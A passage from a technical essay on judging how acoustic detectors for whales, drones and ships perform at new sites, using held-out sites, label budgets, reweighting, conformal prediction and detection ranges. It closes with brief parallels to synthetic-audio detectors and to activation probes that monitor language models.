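One could object that this argument is out of date, because a network trained on thousands of hours of sound from all over the world has probably already been exposed to noise like the new harbour's.

The objection doesn't affect the first premise, because what a sample can estimate depends on how it was drawn, not on the size of the model. The third premise also still holds, because if a pump at the new site sounds exactly like a whale, no model can tell their recordings apart. A large model can use finer detail, so it should make such mistakes less often, but measuring how often it makes them at a particular site requires labels.

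The objection is strongest against the second premise, since a place that resembles the training data isn't really new. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions hasn't closed. In the drone tests by Reuter and colleagues, pre-training on general sounds reduced the difference in detection rate only from 16 points to 14. Simulating different microphones during training then raised the detection rate by 3 points in unfamiliar conditions and barely changed it in familiar ones. Pre-training improved the detector more, but the microphone simulation, which drew on knowledge of how the sites differ, did more to close the gap. The published 126-language system lost 17 points in babble, despite its size.

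Good results for large models can also be misleading. Ghani and colleagues warn that test recordings from public archives may overlap with the pre-training data, in which case a supposedly new site isn't new to the model. *DeepForestSound* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing its forest detector with BirdNET and Perch 2.0 on 1,200 one-minute recordings from locations outside its training data. However, its F1 scores use the best threshold for each species, which a user without labels couldn't find.

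Some users apply a detector in a new environment without measuring its error rate there. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* applies BirdNET to an African savanna and states that its precision for most species is unknown because no expert has checked the detections.

A detector's success at many sites is evidence that it will work at the next one, assuming the next site is like those already tried.

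### Testing on whole sites

Leave-one-site-out evaluation measures how a detector performs at sites it was not trained on. The engineer trains the detector on all sites but one, tests it on the remaining site, and repeats this until each site has been used for testing. The average result estimates performance at a new site from the same population of sites.

The number of tested sites limits what an engineer can claim about a detector at a new site. If the new site is in effect a random draw from the same population as S tested sites, the chance that the detector performs worse there than at any of them is 1/(S + 1). That is one in six for five sites and one in 21 for twenty, and recording more clips at the same sites doesn't change it.

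*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* shows how much the choice of split between training and test data can matter. Its benchmark has 54,507 recordings from 20 hydrophone stations off Atlantic Canada, and the task is to tell whether a ship was within 50 km. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) had an AUC of 0.661 with a random split and 0.612 with whole stations held out, a difference of 0.049 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.056).

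The split also affects which model looks better. With random splits, the random forest scored 0.661 and logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, scored 0.622. At unseen stations they scored almost the same, 0.612 and 0.611. The study didn't formally test this contrast, but it would be unwise to choose the more complicated model based on the random split alone.

Uncertainty has to be computed over stations too. Resampling whole stations gives an interval of 0.582 to 0.648 for the AUC at unseen stations. Treating every recording as independent would make the interval several times too narrow.

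Even if a detector's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same in a new environment, its precision changes with how common the events are. The share of recordings with a ship nearby ranged from 0.49% to 99.8% across deployments. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 8% at the lowest share and almost 100% at the highest.

Holding out recording sessions is a weaker test than holding out sites, but much better than a random split. Shulman (2026), in *EchoHawk*, found that 1,332 drone files in a public collection came from only 257 continuous recordings. With a random split, a random forest detected 93.7% of the drone clips at a 5% false-alarm rate. When Shulman kept all the clips from each recording together in either the training set or the test set, it detected 87.5%, so the share of missed clips roughly doubled.

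Even the lower figure may be too high. The drone clips come from one collection and the other sounds from two different ones, so any clue common to the whole drone collection still appears in both the training and test data. A split supports claims only about the kind of new data it holds out, which is new sessions in the same collections for Shulman's split and new stations in one monitoring programme for the hydrophone study's. Neither provides much evidence about how a detector would perform in another ocean with another hydrophone.

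### How many labels the new site requires

Labels from the new site remove the need for any of these assumptions. To estimate a rate near p to within d, with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

independent clips. For a false-alarm rate near 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is 3.84 · 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 460 clips without an event. If the detector raises no false alarm at all in n clips, the engineer can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

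| Claim about the new site | Labelled clips needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate near 5%, to within 2 points | 460 without an event |
| False-alarm rate near 1%, to within half a point | 1,500 without an event |
| Detection rate near 90%, to within 5 points | 140 with an event |
| False-alarm rate below 1%, after no false alarms | 300 without an event |
| At most one false alarm a day from one-second clips, after no false alarms | 260,000 without an event |

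Measuring the false-alarm rate takes little work. At three seconds each, 460 clips are 23 minutes of sound, and they can be recorded in a season when the animals are away, provided the noise is similar when the animals return. Measuring the detection rate takes far more work. If 1% of clips contain a call, someone must go through about 14,000 random clips, or nearly 12 hours of sound, to find 140 that do.

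Confirming a very low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of recording. A rate of 1% on one-second clips means 36 false alarms an hour, which Reuter and colleagues say may be too many for a stand-alone alarm. Showing that a detector raises at most one false alarm a day takes three full days of drone-free recording with no false alarms.

These numbers hold only if the clips are independent, and clips from the same night aren't. If m clips come from each night and false alarms on any two of them have a correlation of ρ, a sample of n clips is equivalent to only n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent clips. With 46 clips from each of ten nights and a correlation of 0.1, the 460 clips are equivalent to 84, and the margin grows from 2 points to almost 5. Spreading the same number of clips over more nights narrows the margin without adding listening time.

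### Correcting a biased sample

Random clips rarely contain a call, so people prefer to label the clips that the detector reports. This saves time but biases the sample. Suppose the detector reports 500 of 10,000 clips from a new site. A biologist checks 200 random clips from those 500 and 200 random clips from the rest, and finds 60 calls in the first group and 2 in the second.

The detector found an estimated 61% of the calls. Each checked report represents 2.5 clips, and each checked clip that the detector did not report represents 47.5. The 60 calls among the checked reports therefore represent about 150 calls, and the two missed calls represent 95. Without these weights, the detection rate would be 60 of 62, or 97%. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only two missed calls. The 95% interval for the share of unreported clips that contain a call is 0.1% to 3.6%, and this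 uncertainty alone allows a detection rate from about 31% to 93%.

The general formula for accuracy is

estimated accuracy = Σ w(x) · c(x) / Σ w(x), with w(x) = p_site(x) / p_labelled(x),

where c(x) is 1 if the detector classified clip x correctly and 0 if it didn't. This is importance weighting again, but on safer ground. The labelled and unlabelled clips now come from the same site, so p(y|x) is the same for both as long as the choice of clips depended only on the recordings.

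In the example, the biologist knows the weights. If someone chose the clips by a more complicated rule, the weights have to be estimated from the data. Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, tested this approach on 1,620 recordings of 15 kinds of place, such as parks and trams. They chose between 50 and 1,550 clips by five rules, estimated the weights from embeddings in three ways, and compared the weighted accuracy with the accuracy on all the clips.

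The best way to estimate the weights depended on how the clips were chosen. When each new clip was as far as possible from those already chosen, the unweighted accuracy estimate was too low, and weights from logistic regression largely corrected it. When the sample consisted of the most central clip from each cluster, the same weights overcorrected, while weights based on local density came close to the true accuracy. When the sample consisted of the clips on which the classifier was least confident, no weights helped, probably because there were no confident answers to give more weight to.

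Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues consider plain random sampling unreliable because its results vary so much between draws. This seems too harsh. The engineer can calculate that variation in advance and reduce it with more labels, but nobody can tell from a biased sample whether a correction has overshot. Random sampling within groups, as in the biologist's example, keeps this advantage and saves much of the labour.

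### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the detector's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe the usual procedure. The engineer takes n labelled clips that played no part in training and gives each a score that is high when its true label looks unlikely to the detector. One minus the detector's probability for that label will do. The cut-off q is the k-th smallest score, where

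k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

For a new clip, the set contains every label whose score is at most q. If the new clip and the n labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the score of the new clip's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability at least 1 − α, however inaccurate the detector is.

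A sound detector's prediction set can contain "event", "no event", both or neither, and someone can listen to the clips that get both labels. In the one-band example, suppose the engineer uses many clips from the old site and an α of 1%. The set then contains "no event" for levels below 47 dB and "event" for levels above 43 dB. About 15% of clips fall between 43 and 47 dB and get both labels, and 99% of the sets contain the correct label.

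At the louder site, 37% of noise-only clips measure more than 47 dB and get only the label "event". The share of prediction sets that contain the right label drops to 81%, or to about 63% if events are rare. The guarantee fails because clips from the two sites aren't exchangeable, and the failure can't be detected from the sets alone.

Labels from the louder site restore the guarantee, and the sets are again right 99% of the time. With the same detector, though, the range that gets both labels becomes 37.8 to 52.2 dB. That range includes 81% of the clips, and a person now has to listen to each of them.

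The guarantee is also only an average over all clips. If 1% of clips contain a whale call, a prediction set that always contains only "no event" is right 99% of the time but misses every call. Calibrating separately on clips with and without events avoids this, but with an α of 1% it requires at least 99 labelled calls from the new site.

Zhou and colleagues address a related weakness, that the average can hide failures on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their tests, a network classified images of tissue as tumour or normal. Of the new images, 90% came from the hospital that had supplied the training data and 10% from another. After calibration on labels from this mixture, the sets contained the right answer for 90% of images on average, as guaranteed, but much less often for the images on which the network was unreliable.

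Their remedy relies on a smaller problem, predicting when the old network is wrong. They train an audit model on some of the new labels to estimate r(x), the probability that the network's answer for x is correct. With two classes, r(x) then replaces the network's probability for its answer, and 1 − r(x) replaces its probability for the other class. They use the remaining labels to set the cut-off. In the one-band example, an audit model could learn that the answer "event" is usually wrong at 47 dB at the louder site.

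With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, the audited sets covered the unreliable cases better and stayed about as small as the standard ones. None of the tests used sound. The method makes better use of labels from the new conditions but still needs them. Zhou and colleagues note that a good audit model is hard to train with very few labels.

### A stated operating range

Without labels from the new site, the engineer needs an assumption about how it differs from the old one. In acoustics, the engineer can make an unusually good one because the powers of the call and the background add. The engineer can record the new site's background, mix it with labelled calls from the old site, and measure the detection rate at each SNR. This method assumes that the animals don't call louder in noise and that the mixtures resemble real recordings, and both assumptions can fail.

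The result can take the form of an operating range, such as "finds 90% of calls with an SNR of at least 0 dB between 1 and 4 kHz". If a call has a level of L₁ at one metre and loses 6 dB with each doubling of distance, it reaches that SNR out to a distance of

r = 10^((L₁ − N − SNR_min)/20) metres,

where N is the noise level in the same band. For a 90 dB call and a minimum SNR of 0 dB, the range is 316 metres in 40 dB of noise and 158 metres in 46 dB. Six decibels of extra noise thus halve the range and reduce the monitored area to a quarter, even if the detector works exactly as specified.

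Real sites don't follow this formula closely. In *Sound advice*, Sharma, Kezia and Seshadri (2026) played pure tones at about 80 dB in five harvested rice fields in southern India and recorded them from 50 to 300 metres away. Five people then judged whether they could hear and see each tone in the recordings. The chance of detection fell to 50% at about 100 metres for a 1 kHz tone, but at about 250 metres for tones of 4 to 6 kHz.

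The recorder's direction mattered just as much. Recorders facing the loudspeaker had an 81% chance of picking up a tone, and those facing away had a 14% chance, although the manufacturer describes the microphone as omnidirectional. Detection also varied between fields that looked alike. In the study's statistical model, under conditions that give a 50% chance of detection in an average field, the chance is about 75% in the best field and about 22% in the worst.

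Sharma and colleagues didn't measure the SNR, and they caution that their results describe human observers, not automatic classifiers. An engineer can learn from these results how range varies, but not what the range of a particular detector will be.

A detection distance also means little without the loudness of the source. In *Detection Range of Acoustic Monitoring Devices in an Open Grassland Ecosystem*, Schuster, Walston and Little (2026) played the calls of six bird species at three volumes in Nebraska. A listener had a 50% chance of finding a northern bobwhite's call in recordings made 92 metres away at the medium volume and 212 metres away at the high volume.

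Equipment affects detection range even in the same water. In *Can you hear me?*, Todd, Kavanagh and colleagues (2025) played porpoise sounds to three devices on one mooring in Ireland. They report effective detection radii of 220, 241 and 297 metres, so the third device monitored about 80% more area than the first. The effective detection radius is the distance within which a device misses as many sounds as it detects farther away. The played sounds were much quieter than the loudest porpoise clicks, so the ranking of the devices is more useful than the distances.

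A good specification gives both distance and SNR. *Acoustic Drone Package Delivery Detection* (2026) describes its network as reliable up to 100 metres and able to handle city noise down to an SNR of −22 dB, where the noise has about 160 times the power of the drone. The network can do this because it uses motor noise near 5,000 Hz, so the −22 dB figure may not hold where the background is loud at those frequencies. The kind of noise also affects range. The 12 dB difference between rain and other animals' calls reported earlier corresponds to a factor of four in distance.

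Ranges from field recordings need some caution. Vilhurin and colleagues report an AUC of 97.2% for near and medium-distance drones and 93.8% for distant ones, but people judged those distances by ear, so the test probably included no drones too faint for them to hear.

### What a drift alarm can justify

After installation, an engineer can compare new recordings with a reference set and raise an alarm when a statistical test finds a difference. The alarm is a good reason to withdraw the old error rate and collect new labels. It doesn't show that the detector has become worse, since a 6 dB drop in noise would trigger the alarm as readily as a 6 dB rise. Zhou and colleagues also distinguish between detecting a shift and detecting failures. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate will also trigger the alarm about 18 times a year when nothing has changed.

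If a test for covariate shift raises no alarm, it has found no change in the features it monitors, but the detector's error rate can rise without such a change. Labelling a small random sample every month takes more work, but it measures the error rate directly.

### Detectors of other things

The three premises don't depend on sound, so they should apply to any learned detector, including the closely related programs that distinguish real recordings from synthetic ones. In *SynSFX*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two such detectors, AASIST and EAT-AASIST, on sound effects from seven AI generators. They then tested them on real recordings from a new collection, on the output of a new commercial generator, and on both. The table gives equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags.

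| Test clips | AASIST | EAT-AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar real sources and generators | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| New real source, familiar generators | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| Familiar real sources, new generator | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| New real source, new generator | 26.2% | 30.1% |

Almost all the loss in performance comes from the new generator. A wrong threshold can't explain it, because each equal error rate uses a threshold chosen on the test clips. Li and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the traces of seven particular generators. This shift is the reverse of the usual problem with noise, where the background changes and the wanted sound stays much the same. Only one new generator was tested, so the results show that a large loss can happen, not how large it typically is. Estimating the typical loss would take more generators rather than more clips from this one, just as estimating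 it for harbour noise would take recordings from more than one harbour.

Similar losses occur in detectors that monitor language models. A probe is a small classifier that takes as its input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. A standard probe averages its score over all n tokens (words or pieces of words),

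score = (1/n) · Σ w · x(j),

where x(j) is the activation at token j and w holds the learned weights. Ten relevant tokens make up a tenth of a 100-token prompt but only a thousandth of a 10,000-token one. A probe that takes the highest score over the tokens instead of the average did better on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues still found that broad generalisation required varied training data as well as a better design.

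*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.63, while one that describes each activation by its similarity to fixed reference examples had an AUC of 0.75. At least 12 points of AUC were therefore recoverable without new labels. But for probes that imitate a classifier of unsafe text, both designs had an AUC of about 0.78.

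There is also evidence that a detector can stay useful in a new environment without being refitted. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when a language model had mixed up which facts in its prompt belonged together. When the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of competing information changed, the same probe still did better than the model's own confidence, by 0.10 on average across six models. However, each test changed only one thing, and the probe's error rate could rise without it losing this lead if the model's confidence also became less reliable.

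The argument and the practical methods also apply to text probes. A developer can hold out whole generators or whole types of prompt instead of whole sites, and 460 harmless prompts estimate a 5% false-alarm rate as precisely as 460 empty clips. The physics of sound doesn't apply, because an acoustic engineer can measure the background, add it to old calls and calculate the effect of 6 dB more noise, while text has no such background to add and no SNR. A developer can easily measure the length of a prompt and could state the range of lengths in which a probe works, but two prompts of the same length can differ in ways that no single number describes.
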